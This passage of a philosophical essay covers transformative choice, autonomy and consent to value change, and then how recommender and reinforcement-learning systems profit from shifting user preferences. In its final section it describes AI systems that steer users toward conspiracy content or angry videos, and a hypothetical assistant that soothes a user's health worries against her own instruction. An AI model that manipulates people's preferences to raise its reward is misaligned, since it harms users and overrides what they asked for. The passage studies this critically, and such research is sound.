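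Given reasons can run out when two options are "on a par", which means that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose that having a child would be better for a woman in some ways and worse in others, and that neither life is better overall. As with the extra £100 a year for city life, the offer of a part-time nanny might not settle the choice. Chang thinks that the woman can then commit herself to something distinctive about one option, such as the bond between parent and child. Her commitment creates a new reason, which can make having the child what she has most reason to do. It also changes her, because the two lives used to be on a par for her. But if having a child would make her suicidal, her given reasons rule it out, and committing herself to it can't change that.

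A person can also select an option without committing to it. She "plumps" if she selects it arbitrarily, and "drifts" if she follows her friends or lets a fear of deathbed regret decide for her. (Ullmann-Margalit's drifters are different, since they make a big change through small decisions without noticing.)

Chang's account explains how someone can make a decision her own when her reasons don't settle it. It would apply to the village woman if the city's independence and the village's close company are on a par. But if her given reasons come from her present preferences, they favour the city by 10 to 4, so they settle the choice. She is free to commit to the village only if her reasons also depend on what is good about each life, whether or not she values it now. Chang allows either view of reasons, so the woman must partly decide whose standard counts before she can use the account.

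It can also be hard to tell whether someone has committed herself. Chang allows that people can be unaware of their commitments, like a man who thinks of himself as a swinging bachelor but would die for the person he has lived with for decades. A note in *Big Decisions* describes how Phoebe Ellsworth filled in a balance sheet to decide whether to take a job at another university. Halfway through, she complained that it wasn't coming out right and she needed more pluses on the other side. Perhaps she had already committed herself, but she may just have had an ordinary preference that the balance sheet left out.

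Chang's limits offer some protection against other people's influence. A recruiter can't get someone to create a decisive reason for a clearly worse career, and if he relies on fear or peer pressure, she has drifted into the career rather than committed to it. But if two careers are on a par, a stirring speech might win her real commitment to the one that serves his interests. This is mostly harmless if it happens once, since the career she chose is no worse than the other.

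It could do more harm if it happened repeatedly. Suppose village life is on a par with city life on £30,100 a year, and also with city life on £30,000. The woman could leave the better-paid city job for the village, and later leave the village for the worse-paid one. She would end up £100 a year poorer, although neither move took her to a worse option. Her commitment to the village gives her a reason not to make the second move, but only while she keeps that commitment.

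### Small steps and where they lead

Ullmann-Margalit doubted that anyone could rationally "opt", by which she meant knowingly make a big, irrevocable choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia connects this doubt to her earlier work with Sidney Morgenbesser on "picking", as when a shopper takes one of several identical cans of soup. People may even have to pick their basic values, since they can't justify those values by appealing to them.

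She therefore advised people to act reasonably instead. Opting is hard because the change is abrupt and can't be undone, so a reasonable person tries to make it more gradual and easier to undo. For example, a couple might live together before marrying. Ullmann-Margalit and Sunstein discuss the same strategy in an earlier paper. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes that paper as a survey of ways to handle hard decisions, such as following a rule, delegating the choice or breaking it into smaller ones.

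The advice is for people who know they have a choice, which excludes drifters and also converts, who see no real alternative. In a note, *Big Decisions* also counts people who lose a religion, and people who join or leave communism, as converts. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, quotes the playwright Alan Bennett on the "dreary safari" that takes some people from the political left to the right as they age. This is probably drifting, since few of them could say when the change began.

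Small steps work well when the difficulty is ignorance. A couple can live together to find out whether they get on at home. But the steps may also change what the couple want, and the Stanford Encyclopedia raises the question of whether each step towards a transformation could be rational when making the whole change at once would not be.

An invented model shows how this could happen. Suppose that the village woman's devoutness runs from 0 to 10 and that she is now at 0. At every level, she would most like to be one level more devout than she is, and she likes a life less the further it is from this ideal. If she is at level d, her utility for living at level x is:

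u_d(x) = −(x − d − 1)²

At level 0, she assigns −1 to staying there, 0 to moving up one level, and −81 to living at level 10. She would gladly move up one level but refuse to go all the way to level 10. Once she is at level 1, her ideal is level 2, so she takes another step. After ten steps she is at level 10 and assigns −121 to her old life at level 0.

She could have reversed any of these steps, but this didn't protect her, because it would help only if she still wanted to go back. At level 1 she gives −4 to going back and −1 to staying, so she doesn't want to go back.

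So the woman can approve of each step without approving of the end by the standard she started with. She could have avoided this by looking ahead. Pettigrew describes a strategy called sophisticated choice, in which a person predicts how he will choose later and takes that into account now. Suppose he wants to spend five minutes on social media but knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty. He should treat thirty minutes as the result of logging on, and so stay off. By the same reasoning, the woman at level 0 should compare −1 with −81 and refuse the first step. If someone else knew where the steps led and hid it from her, her approval of the first step is very little evidence that she would have accepted the rest.

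But the refusal the woman would have given at the start shouldn't always decide the matter. At eighteen, Gina might have refused to spend her Saturday nights listening to string quartets for the rest of her life. If such a refusal were enough to condemn the result, very little education would be justified. It seems to matter whether the steps gave the person reasons or only new wants. If the woman became more devout because she found that prayer made her more patient with her family, she could explain this to her earlier self, who might understand. If she became more devout only through habit, she could only report that she had changed. This test isn't decisive, since some good reasons may make sense only to people who have had the experience.

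The woman could compare each step with where she started instead of with the previous step. She might write down how devout she is willing to become, keep her flat in the city for a year, and stop to think if she reaches the limit. Pettigrew describes a stricter strategy, resolute choice, in which a person adopts the plan she now prefers and follows it exactly. He objects that such a person could never form new preferences and act on them. A limit that only makes the woman stop and think avoids this objection, though by the time she reaches it she may no longer remember why she set it there.

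### Whether the new values are a person's own

Pettigrew examines what changes of this kind mean for autonomy, which he describes as self-authorship. On Kant's demanding view, autonomous preferences must arise from the will and have no outside cause. Later philosophers allow that preferences shaped by upbringing and genes can be autonomous, as long as the person would endorse them on reflection. Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin take endorsing a preference to mean having a second-order preference in favour of it, but others understand endorsement differently.

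Pettigrew points out that all of these endorsement accounts need to say when the person must endorse the preferences. If she must endorse them while she has them, an addict who approves of his craving counts as autonomous, which some philosophers want to deny. If she must endorse them at some other time, many people who have had transformative experiences won't count as autonomous. Pettigrew, for example, doesn't currently endorse the preferences he would have as an adoptive father. Requiring endorsement both before and after the change wouldn't help, because it would exclude the father along with the addict.

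It is also unclear who has to be autonomous. A gambler might tell a casino not to let him play beyond a certain point. When he reaches that point, he loses an option he would have taken, and many theorists think this reduces a person's autonomy. But if what matters is his autonomy over his whole life, he may be more autonomous because he kept control of it. Pettigrew considers saying that each self can be autonomous at a time and the whole person over a lifetime, but he objects that we would still need to know which kind of autonomy takes precedence when they conflict.

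He says in his conclusion that he doesn't offer an answer to any of these problems. Callard's and Chang's accounts, though not theories of autonomy, suggest a way to distinguish the addict from at least some adoptive fathers. An addict usually hasn't worked towards his craving or committed himself to it, whereas a man may spend years trying to become someone who puts a child first.

This approach and the endorsement accounts can disagree. In a harsher version of Pettigrew's adoption nudge, the government wears a man down with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail, and even after learning of its methods he is glad that it did. His preferences are autonomous if it is enough that he endorses them while he has them. But he never aspired to be a father, and in Chang's sense he probably drifted into fatherhood.

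To Pettigrew, the government's methods seem incompatible with autonomy. This is surely right about the decision to adopt, but less clearly right about the man's love for the child ten years later. By then he will have sat through school plays, apologised for losing his temper and changed his mind about what a good father does. This effort was his own, and it is much the same kind that Callard describes. He could reasonably think of the love as his and still believe that the government had wronged him.

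## What valid consent to a change of values requires

The man whom officials wore down into adopting a child would have much less to complain about if they had asked him openly and he had validly consented. But he would have been consenting to a change in his own priorities, and it is not obvious that anyone can do that in advance.

### The usual conditions

Most of the work on this question comes from medical ethics. *Giving Consent to the Ineffable* (Villiger, 2024) lists five elements that accounts of informed consent typically include: disclosure by the doctor, and the patient's understanding, capacity, voluntariness and permission.

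Villiger applies these conditions to psychedelic-assisted therapy, in which a patient takes a drug such as psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, with a therapist's support. A session can produce "ego dissolution", the sense of no longer existing as a separate self. It can also change the patient's values and personality.

Understanding is the hardest condition to meet. A doctor can tell a patient that her ego may dissolve and her values may change, but the patient can't know what either would be like. Jennett, a student fellow at Santa Clara University's ethics centre, distinguishes understanding a risk from appreciating how it applies to oneself. For example, someone who wants her ears pierced can understand that piercings sometimes cause raised scars, and appreciate that her existing scar tissue makes them more likely for her. Jennett thinks that nobody can appreciate in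 this way what it would be like to be a different person.

Some writers say that patients lack the capacity to make such decisions. Villiger replies that any theory of capacity must count most ordinary adults as having it most of the time. It would be odd if no one, including doctors and judges, had the capacity to make certain medical decisions. This seems right, though a patient may well lack capacity for the few hours the drug lasts.

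Transformative treatments can also make consent less voluntary. *Psychedelics in Mental Health*, an overview of a journal's special issue, describes interviews in which people with treatment-resistant depression were influenced by both hope and demoralization when considering a psychedelic trial. Desperation alone can't make consent involuntary, or few people could consent to cancer surgery. The people giving the treatment are a more serious worry. Bioethics Today's *The Hopkins-Oxford Psychedelics Ethics (HOPE) Working Group Consensus Statement* mentions past abuses of psychiatric patients and prisoners. Researchers also believe psychedelics make people more suggestible during the session and for some time afterward, so a therapist might influence which new values a patient acquires.

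### Whether consent is impossible

In *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, Jacobs (2023) argues that patients can't give informed consent, at least as doctors now use the term, to the transformative parts of this treatment. As Villiger explains the argument, informed consent is partly meant to help patients make decisions that fit their values. A patient can do this only if she understands what the treatment would mean for her, and she can't find that out until she has had it. A longer consent form couldn't supply this information.

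Jacobs more or less equates a decision that fits the patient's values with a rational one, so his argument is open to many of the objections to Paul's. There is also some evidence against the assumption that people are unusually bad at predicting how they will feel about transformative outcomes. Villiger's survey of the debate cites a meta-analysis which found that people predict these feelings no worse than their feelings about familiar outcomes.

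Even if Paul is right that nobody can rationally choose a transformative experience by imagining it, it doesn't follow that nobody can consent to one. People often consent to things they can't evaluate. Volunteers in the first human trial of a drug agree to take it although nobody knows what its effects will be. They understand what the researchers will do to them and that the results are uncertain. Consent also gives a person control over what others may do to her, and she exercises that control when she agrees to a change while acknowledging that she doesn't know who she will be afterwards.

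Jennett shares Jacobs's conclusion and illustrates it with cases that make it less plausible. In one, an eighteen-year-old has an abortion to continue her education. She is certain of her decision, and the clinician has told her about the physical effects. Afterwards she feels much more grief than she expected, and she gives up business studies for a career in women's health. Jennett concludes that the woman could not have given informed consent. Jennett thinks a patient who had cosmetic eyelid surgery did consent, because the surgery didn't change the patient's core values, but says such an operation could easily have been transformative.

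On this view, two patients could receive the same information, understand it equally well and be equally sure, yet only one would have consented, because of something that happened later. But a clinician needs to know whether she has permission before she hands over the pills. If the young woman couldn't consent to the abortion because it might change her, she also couldn't consent to the care involved in continuing the pregnancy, since having a child might change her at least as much.

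The view is also hard to apply to refusals. Jennett describes a 57-year-old with burns over 65% of the body who began to refuse surgery and dressing changes, although doctors warned that this would probably be fatal. The patient expressed regret at a late stage and died of infection. Jennett says the moral problem was that doctors had asked for decisions that assumed the patient could understand what life after treatment would be like, not that the patient felt regret.

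If a patient's inability to imagine life after treatment invalidates her agreement to it, it should presumably invalidate her refusal too. Someone else would then have to decide, but her doctors know no better than she does what that life would be like for her. Most people think a competent adult may refuse an operation even if she can't imagine life after it. Doctors need her permission to operate, but not to leave her alone. This makes sense if consent is mainly meant to give people control over what happens to them, and much less sense if it is meant to make sure they choose well.

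### Consent to acknowledged ignorance

A post on a BMJ medical ethics blog defends a much less demanding standard. It points out that informed consent requires people to receive the relevant clinical information, understand it and weigh it voluntarily, but has never required them to know exactly who they will become.

William Smith and Dominic Sisti apply a similar standard to psilocybin, but they would tell patients more than doctors usually do. They propose a form to warn patients that they may feel they have lost themselves, that they may become more extroverted and open to new ideas, and that nobody can tell them exactly what the experience is like. Smith and Sisti point out that people validly consent to marriage, a new job and ordinary psychotherapy without being able to imagine these fully.

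Villiger thinks these comparisons fail because a psychedelic experience is much stranger than a new job and can change someone in a single session. Psychotherapy usually changes people over months or years, so a patient can reconsider after each appointment and stop. Someone who dislikes a new city can move back, but a psychedelic patient has little control over the session once it has started and may not be able to undo its effects.

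The strangeness seems less important, because if a patient can knowingly accept some ignorance, it isn't clear why she can't accept more. But her inability to stop the change matters a great deal, because she has to agree to all of it at the start.

Villiger considers parenthood a better comparison, since it is also irreversible and very new to the person. But he doesn't think it settles the matter, because prospective parents have more clues about what to expect, and doctors have duties to vulnerable patients that partners don't have to each other. Paul has also questioned whether people can validly consent to becoming parents.

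A person can accept the risk of changes that nobody can foresee, but those asking for her consent must also tell her what they do know. A sect might truthfully tell a recruit that she will change in ways she can't yet imagine. If its leaders know that most recruits give them their savings within a year but don't tell her, her agreement to an unknown change is not valid consent to that one. A warning that "your values may change" is therefore enough only if the people giving it don't know how values usually change or how often.

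### Testimony, stages and a right to stop

Villiger argues that some patients can meet even Jacobs's demanding standard. He contrasts them with one of Paul's examples, a saxophonist who has been blind from birth and is considering an operation that would let him see. The saxophonist's career and his way of understanding the world depend on touch and sound. He likes his life, and sight could improve it or disrupt the things he values most. Paul therefore doubts that the saxophonist can give informed consent.

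A severely depressed patient usually wants to escape her present point of view. She can't imagine a psychedelic session, but she knows what her depression is like and can ask how often the treatment relieves it. Villiger cites a meta-analysis in which 57% of patients responded to treatment and 45% went into remission. In two groups of studies, with 250 and 110 participants, 0.9% had negative symptoms after a session.

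This could justify a choice even if the patient doesn't know what ego dissolution is like. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she assigns a utility of 10 to her present life, 60 to life in remission and 0 to a worse illness. If she estimates the probability of remission at 0.45, of no change at 0.54 and of getting worse at 0.01, treatment has an expected utility of 0.45 × 60 + 0.54 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 32.4, well above the 10 she assigns to her present life.

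Villiger says these figures are preliminary. They come from small, carefully controlled trials that gave patients a lot of support and excluded people with psychotic or bipolar disorders. He also thinks the argument works less well for smokers who want to quit, since they may not hate their present lives. In one study, smokers took psychedelics to help them quit, and many later said that quitting was one of the least important results. Villiger infers that they had little idea what the treatment would mean for them, and suggests that smokers try more predictable methods first.

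The argument works best when the patient's present and later standards agree, as they usually do about severe depression. It doesn't justify every change that might come with recovery. The patient might also lose interest in her marriage, or acquire religious beliefs that she would now find absurd. She has a clear reason to want the recovery, but her consent to the other changes may have to rest on acknowledging her ignorance about them.

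Villiger doesn't say whether consent needs to meet Jacobs's standard. In a note, he accepts that many participants in the earlier trials probably couldn't have met it, because the evidence about risks and benefits was too limited. If the standard is correct, those participants may not have given valid consent to the trials that produced the evidence, which is a good reason to think the standard is too strict.

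It is more reasonable to require people who offer to change someone's values to reduce her ignorance where they can and give her chances to reconsider. They can start with testimony. Villiger wants clinicians to discuss former patients' accounts with new patients, to show how the transformation is connected to the recovery. Patients should also hear from people who declined the treatment and from people who regretted having it. The village woman should talk to people who stayed in the city and to people who returned and believe again. But testimony has a drawback. Some researchers think that psychedelics amplify expectations, so a patient who reads many accounts of mystical union may be more likely to experience it herself.

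Consenting in stages gives people time to reconsider. Jennett notes that patients in California who want medical help to die must ask their doctor twice, at least 48 hours apart, and a third time in writing. Waiting can show whether the wish is stable, though not what death is like. Stages are more useful for treatments that take several sessions, because the patient can learn from each one, but perhaps not much. *Learning from boundlessness* surveyed 90 people who had had transformative psychedelic experiences, and 59 of them said they had also had ones that were not transformative. An uneventful first session is therefore weak evidence that the second will be uneventful too.

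### What people can report after treatment

Evidence from former patients has a further weakness, which *Transformative Treatments* (Paul and Healy, 2018) identifies in studies of treatments that change people deeply. Such a treatment may alter the standards by which people judge their lives. Random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups similar at the start, but they may be using different standards by the time researchers question them.

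Suppose treated patients rate their lives at 7 out of 10 on average, and untreated patients rate theirs at 5. The treatment might have improved the patients' lives, or it might have made them care less about money and more about nature, so that they rate much the same lives more highly. A larger trial wouldn't show which explanation is correct, and someone who uses her present standard to decide whether to have the treatment needs to know.

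This affects some of Villiger's evidence more than the rest. He reports that, 6 to 14 months after their last session, an average of 76% of participants in several studies rated their psychedelic experiences among the most meaningful of their lives. A drug that alters what people find meaningful could produce this result by changing their standards. Remission from depression is better evidence, because people who don't share a patient's new outlook can also see that the patient is sleeping and eating again.

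### Interviews with people who went on retreats

For *A Transformative Trip* (2024), Neitzke-Spruill, Beit and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had attended at least one psychedelic retreat. Most of the interviews concerned psilocybin or ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew. The researchers used Paul's two kinds of transformation to classify what people told them.

| Reported change | Participants, out of 26 |
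|---|---|
| New knowledge or understanding | 20 |
| Behaviour | 19 |
| Desires | 18 |
| Values | 13 |
| Identity | 12 |
| Beliefs | 10 |

All but one of the participants reported a personal change, including all 20 who reported new understanding. The researchers conclude that psychedelic experiences can be transformative in Paul's sense. But they counted someone as personally transformed if she reported a change in any one category, and seven people reported a change in only one. The 13 people they counted as reporting a change in values include some who said that their existing values had become stronger or clearer, so probably fewer than 13 acquired different values.

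When asked about consent, 21 participants said they had enough information and felt able to make an informed decision. Two said they hadn't been fully aware of the possible effects and had not technically given informed consent, one answered only that she had felt safe, and two gave no answer. Many had relied on podcasts, documentaries or social media for information, and six credited the retreat organisers, who had an interest in their attending.

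One woman had two bad experiences on a three-day retreat. She twice drank a second cup of ayahuasca, partly because the leader was "adamant that I go deeper". Afterwards she found herself more confrontational and "cold-hearted", which she did not regard as an improvement. She still thought her research had let her make an informed decision. She may have been right about the decision to attend, but her consent to the second cups is more doubtful, because the leader was pressing her and the first cup may already have affected her judgement.

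Neitzke-Spruill and colleagues acknowledge that they can't generalise from this sample, which included nine people found through personal contacts. They couldn't verify what participants told them, and there are no objective criteria for identifying a transformation. One of the researchers, Amy McGuire, consulted for Lykos Therapeutics and had helped organise a retreat that two participants attended. She had also co-written an earlier paper arguing that valid consent to psychedelic therapy is possible.

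The study also included nobody who had considered a retreat and decided against it. All the participants judged their decision after the retreat, by standards that the retreat may have changed. The researchers argue that people's own assessments of their decisions are more relevant to clinical consent than Paul's theory of rational choice is. These assessments are evidence against the claim that such decisions always feel like guesswork. But a person can feel well informed without being so, especially if most of her information came from enthusiasts.

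### Later approval and withdrawal

The participants' later views couldn't count as consent to the retreats in any case. Suppose a surgeon operates on a competent patient who has refused, and the patient wakes up delighted. He can forgive the surgeon and decide not to sue, but he can't make it true that she had his permission when she operated. Similarly, a person who is about to change someone's values needs permission beforehand, and can't rely on approval that the change itself may produce. For the same reason, later regret doesn't show that consent was invalid, since people can knowingly accept a risk that turns out badly.

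Withdrawing consent is more complicated, because the person withdrawing it may no longer have the values she had when she gave it. Suppose the village woman signs up for a year of religious instruction and asks her teachers to make her a believer again. After three months she asks to leave. Her teachers shouldn't use her earlier wish to stay as a reason to keep her there. The next lesson would happen to her as she is now, so she needs to consent to it now, even if she wants to leave because the lessons have changed her.

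Suppose she believes again after nine months. Before the course she wrote to her sister, "If I start to believe, bring me home, whatever I say." Her sister arrives with the letter, and the woman calmly refuses to go. If she is competent and free, her sister can't use the letter to take her home by force. The young Russian who signed away his future estates gave up property, which people can often do irrevocably, whereas the woman was trying to give up control over her own body and mind, and over any attempt to change her back.

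The letter could still entitle the sister to a private conversation to remind the woman why she wrote it. The woman could also have agreed with her teachers that their permission would lapse after six months unless she renewed it while staying somewhere else. Unlike a right to stop, this planned pause would give her a chance to reconsider even if the instruction had removed her wish to leave.

### Cochlear implants for children

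Parents can permit a cochlear implant for their deaf baby, but their permission is not the baby's consent. The baby also has no settled values for the implant to change, so the parents are helping to determine which values the child will form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, many people can decide whether someone else gains a sense through surgery. It adds that gaining or losing a sense makes more difference to a person because most of society is organised for people who see and hear.

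Waiting until the child can decide reduces the implant's likely benefit, because children who receive implants early generally learn spoken language better. A deaf eighteen-year-old would also decide using values she had formed growing up deaf. Like the saxophonist, she might reasonably decline, but that wouldn't show that her parents had been right to wait.

Since nobody can obtain the child's consent, the parents have to justify their choice by her interests. They can't do this by predicting that she will be glad, because she may be glad either way. They might instead compare how many options each choice leaves open. A child with an implant can still learn sign language, and as an adult she can stop wearing the external part of the device. An adult who never had an implant can't recover the early years when it would have helped her most. This seems to me a fairly strong reason to choose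 the implant and teach the child to sign as well. But a child who grows up mainly among hearing people may never belong to a deaf community as she otherwise would have, so the reason isn't decisive.

### Advance directives and dementia

An advance directive is a document in which a competent person says what treatment she would accept or refuse if she lost the capacity to decide. Suppose a retired scholar signs one that refuses antibiotics if she develops severe dementia, because she would find such a life degrading. Ten years later, she catches pneumonia. By then she has severe dementia and has forgotten the directive, but she enjoys music and her garden and seems content.

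The believer could override her letter because she was competent. The scholar no longer has the capacity to revoke her directive or consent to treatment. If only competent people can revoke a directive, hers is still in force, and her doctors must let a contented woman die of an illness they could probably cure. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended directives in cases like this because he thought competent people have a right to shape their lives as a whole. Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors should give more weight to the interests the patient has now.

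The scholar's directive also has the weakness that Jacobs finds in consent to psychedelic therapy. She didn't know what it would be like to have dementia, and she may have imagined constant distress. Her refusal would have more authority if she had spent time with people who had dementia and had written that the refusal applied even if she seemed happy. She would then have considered the situation her doctors face. But she would still have been judging a life by values that the person living it may no longer have.

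Her present reactions also matter, even though she lacks capacity. If she pulled away in terror from a treatment her directive accepted, that would be a reason to stop, although she couldn't formally withdraw her consent. It would be strange to take her fear seriously and ignore her enjoyment of the garden. I would therefore give the directive most weight when it refuses burdensome treatment, and less when it refuses a simple cure for someone who is enjoying her life.

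### A right to change and a right to stay the same

One person can carry out or permit a change to another, but people can also interfere with a transformative choice that someone is making for herself. Farbod Akhlaghi argues that people have a moral right to make such choices for themselves, which he calls the right to revelatory autonomy. *Don't Tell Me to Change* (Silver 2026) explains it as a right to decide for oneself to discover who one will become. Akhlaghi bases the right on the value of self-authorship, the degree of control people have over who they become when they choose to learn what their values will be.

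The right forbids others from interfering arbitrarily to prevent a transformative choice, although extreme circumstances may override it. If the village woman decides to return, her sister can't hide the train ticket just because she thinks the woman will be happier in the city. Presumably the sister can still argue against going, since honest argument leaves the decision to the woman.

Silver accepts Akhlaghi's right and adds a right not to be transformed. In his view, people may affirm who they have been by declining a transformative choice, even if the change would be good for them and for society. His main example comes from *The Terminator*, in which a messenger tells Sarah Connor that her future son will be vital to saving humanity. Silver imagines the messenger demanding that she have the child. He thinks she perhaps ought to agree, given the stakes, but that the demand may still wrong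 her.

Silver also describes Samuel, a seventeen-year-old who has enough credits to start university a year early. He thinks Samuel's parents would wrong Samuel by making him go, even if going early would make him happier. The wrong need not lie in disrupting Samuel's other plans for the year, since he may have none. Silver thinks people can hold values as their own, rather than simply act on urges, only if they have had some part in making themselves who they are. He also thinks that treating the results of a person's past choices as easily replaceable would disrespect those choices.

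This explains why Dracula needs permission to turn someone into a vampire even if every vampire is happy. But Silver may extend the right too far when he suggests that it is wrong even to expect a spouse to move to a very different country. A woman can tell her husband that she badly wants a job abroad, and he can refuse to go. If she threatens to leave him unless he comes, his agreement may not be fully voluntary, though she is also entitled to decide where she lives.

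The right also gives little protection to people who have not yet made many choices of their own. Silver accepts that compelling a newly autonomous person to change does not override autonomously formed preferences. A deaf baby therefore has no claim to remain deaf under this right, and any objection to the implant must be based on the child's interests. Samuel is barely old enough for the right to apply, so he is a less clear example than Silver needs.

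Both rights protect a person's decision to change or to stay as she is. They apply easily to an operation or a move abroad, because there is a moment when she can say yes or no. They apply less easily when software gradually changes what she wants. Even then, she could object that she never agreed, if she noticed the change and still minded it.

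## Why recommender and reinforcement-learning systems gain from shifting preferences

Software can change what its users want even if its builders didn't intend it to. A company that runs a recommender usually wants people to click, buy or stay longer, so it trains the system on records of their behaviour. If people with some preferences click more than people with others, a system that maximises clicks over many months may get more of them by changing what its users prefer.

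### How a recommender learns

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) write in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that commercial recommenders infer what a user likes mainly from her behaviour, often by assuming that she resembles other users who behaved similarly. Many companies have stopped relying on what people say they like, such as their ratings, because it predicts behaviour less well.

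The simplest kind of recommender predicts how likely a user is to click on each item and shows her the ones she is most likely to click. Some companies instead use reinforcement learning, in which a program takes actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing an action in each situation) to increase the total reward over a series of steps. The number of steps it counts is called its horizon. In a recommender, each action is a recommendation and the reward is generally a measure of engagement, such as a click. The program can learn from records of past users or from simulated users modeled on those records.

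Suppose a video site has records of thousands of people who like woodworking. Those who saw only woodworking videos watched for 20 minutes a visit. Those who saw angry political videos watched for 10 minutes on each of their first three visits, but 40 minutes on each visit after that. Over ten visits, the total is 200 minutes for woodworking and 310 for politics. A program that maximises minutes over ten visits will therefore learn to recommend politics.

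The program can do this without any concept of a preference, by learning that one series of recommendations leads to more viewing than another. The political videos increase viewing because they change what people want to watch, but nobody at the company has to know this. The company still bears some responsibility for the result, because it chose to reward minutes watched.

Franklin and colleagues call preference change an "externality" of changing behaviour. They point out that behaviour shapes preferences as well as the other way round, so someone who watches political videos because they are shown to her may come to like them. They cite an argument by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh that this can create a runaway feedback loop, in which each round of recommendations moves the user's preferences further.

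### Earlier versions of the argument

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a general version of this argument in 2019. According to the summary in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), he argued that a system that simply maximises the satisfaction of people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. The paper illustrates this with Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. During training, the assistant has learned that users end up more satisfied if it soothes their worries about health than if it keeps encouraging them to eat well. So it soothes Alice's worries and supports her unhealthy eating, and she does end up satisfied.

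In 2020, David Krueger and his co-authors described auto-induced distributional shift, a change that a system causes in the data it later receives. A news site does this if its recommendations change which stories its readers look for. Carroll and colleagues report that Krueger's group favoured keeping systems "myopic", so that they optimise only one step ahead, but warned that some ways of training a myopic system can still expose it to incentives to influence users. Kasirzadeh and Evans applied the argument to reinforcement-learning recommenders and called the result user tampering.

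Most of this work looked for ways to remove the incentive to shift preferences. Carroll, Russell and colleagues instead ask what a system should maximise if people's preferences can change.

### A model with changing reward functions

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning with a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions and call the result a dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

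- S, the states of the world outside the person;
- Θ, the reward parameters, with one value θ for each cognitive state the person can be in;
- A, the actions the AI system can take;
- T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t), the probability of each next state and next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action;
- R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), a reward function for each θ.

The fourth part lets the system's actions change the person as well as the world. The fifth lets a person in one cognitive state evaluate what happens to her in another, so the model can represent someone who, while calm, objects to how an app treats her when she is angry.

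A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever one would learn about her evaluations at that moment using the best available technique. They doubt that her reward function should count as changed when she rates a second breakfast lower than the first because she has just eaten, but they think current techniques can't reliably separate appetite and belief from preference. A change in θ may therefore be much less than a change of values.

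A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it earns the highest expected total reward when R_θ scores every step. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach. The choice of whether to return to a devout village is ambiguous in this sense, because staying away is best by the woman's current values and returning is best by those of the believer she could become.

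Saying that a system influenced someone also requires a baseline for comparison. Carroll and colleagues use the inaction baseline, which is how the person's reward function would have developed if the system had done nothing. A policy influences the person if it makes any sequence of cognitive states more or less likely than under that baseline. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences the person.

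Under this definition, a program can have an influence incentive without aiming at influence or even representing it. Suppose a designer rewarded a program only for acting as randomly as possible, and its random actions happened to change people. The program would have an influence incentive, although some earlier definitions would call the change an accidental side effect. The broad definition suits recommenders because a woodworker who has become angry about politics has changed whether or not the program aimed at that.

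The baseline is harder to apply to recommenders, because a recommender always has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. The baseline also isn't a standard of what is good for people, because they can change for the worse even when software doesn't influence them.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

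In their main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. If it does, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he has his original outlook at the next step, even if he was a conspiracy theorist before. Each reward function scores a step as follows:

| Bob's outlook | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
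|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The system should never show him this content if the goal is to maximize his original reward function, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but it should always show it if the goal is to maximize the conspiracy theorist's reward function, even when he has gone back to his original outlook. No policy is best under both functions, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

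Someone has to decide which reward function scores each step. One natural answer is to use the outlook Bob has at the time, since he is the one living through it. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward:

U_RT = Σ_t R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Here θ_t is the person's cognitive state at step t, and Σ adds up the rewards over the horizon. Reinforcement-learning recommenders come close to maximising this sum, because they maximise total clicks and a user clicks according to what she wants at that moment. The match is exact only under idealised assumptions, for example, that a user's history reveals her cognitive state and that people in the same state change in the same way.

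Bob starts with his original outlook. If the system shows him conspiracy theories at the first step, he scores that step at −100. He then becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores each later showing at 100. If the system does nothing throughout, he scores every step at 10.

| Horizon | Total from doing nothing | Total from showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
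| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 4 steps | 40 | 200 |

Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H and showing the content earns 100(H − 1) − 100, which is larger whenever H is greater than 2. Delaying the first showing only loses reward, so the best policy is to change Bob immediately and keep him changed. Under his original reward function, three steps of this policy are worth −300, compared with 30 for doing nothing.

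Bob's objection counts against influencing him here, because the first step subtracts 100 from the total reward. A recommender that measures clicks might not register the objection at all. If Bob scrolled past the first video, the system would record a 0. With the other figures unchanged, influencing him would then yield more over just two steps (0 + 100) than not influencing him (10 + 10). The example may therefore understate the incentive that comes from counting clicks.

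### What real-time reward leaves out

Pettigrew rejected a rule very similar to maximising real-time reward as a guide to people's own choices, because it would require them to accept any change that left them better satisfied afterwards. A system that maximises real-time reward can cause such changes in people without asking them.

Like Pettigrew's averaging rule, real-time reward needs a common scale. If the conspiracy theorist's figures were halved to −50 and 50, influence would increase total reward only over four or more steps, and if they were divided by ten, it never would. A company can get a common scale by measuring minutes of viewing under both outlooks, but minutes measure only how much someone watches, and the conspiracy theorist's extra hour may be worth nothing to him.

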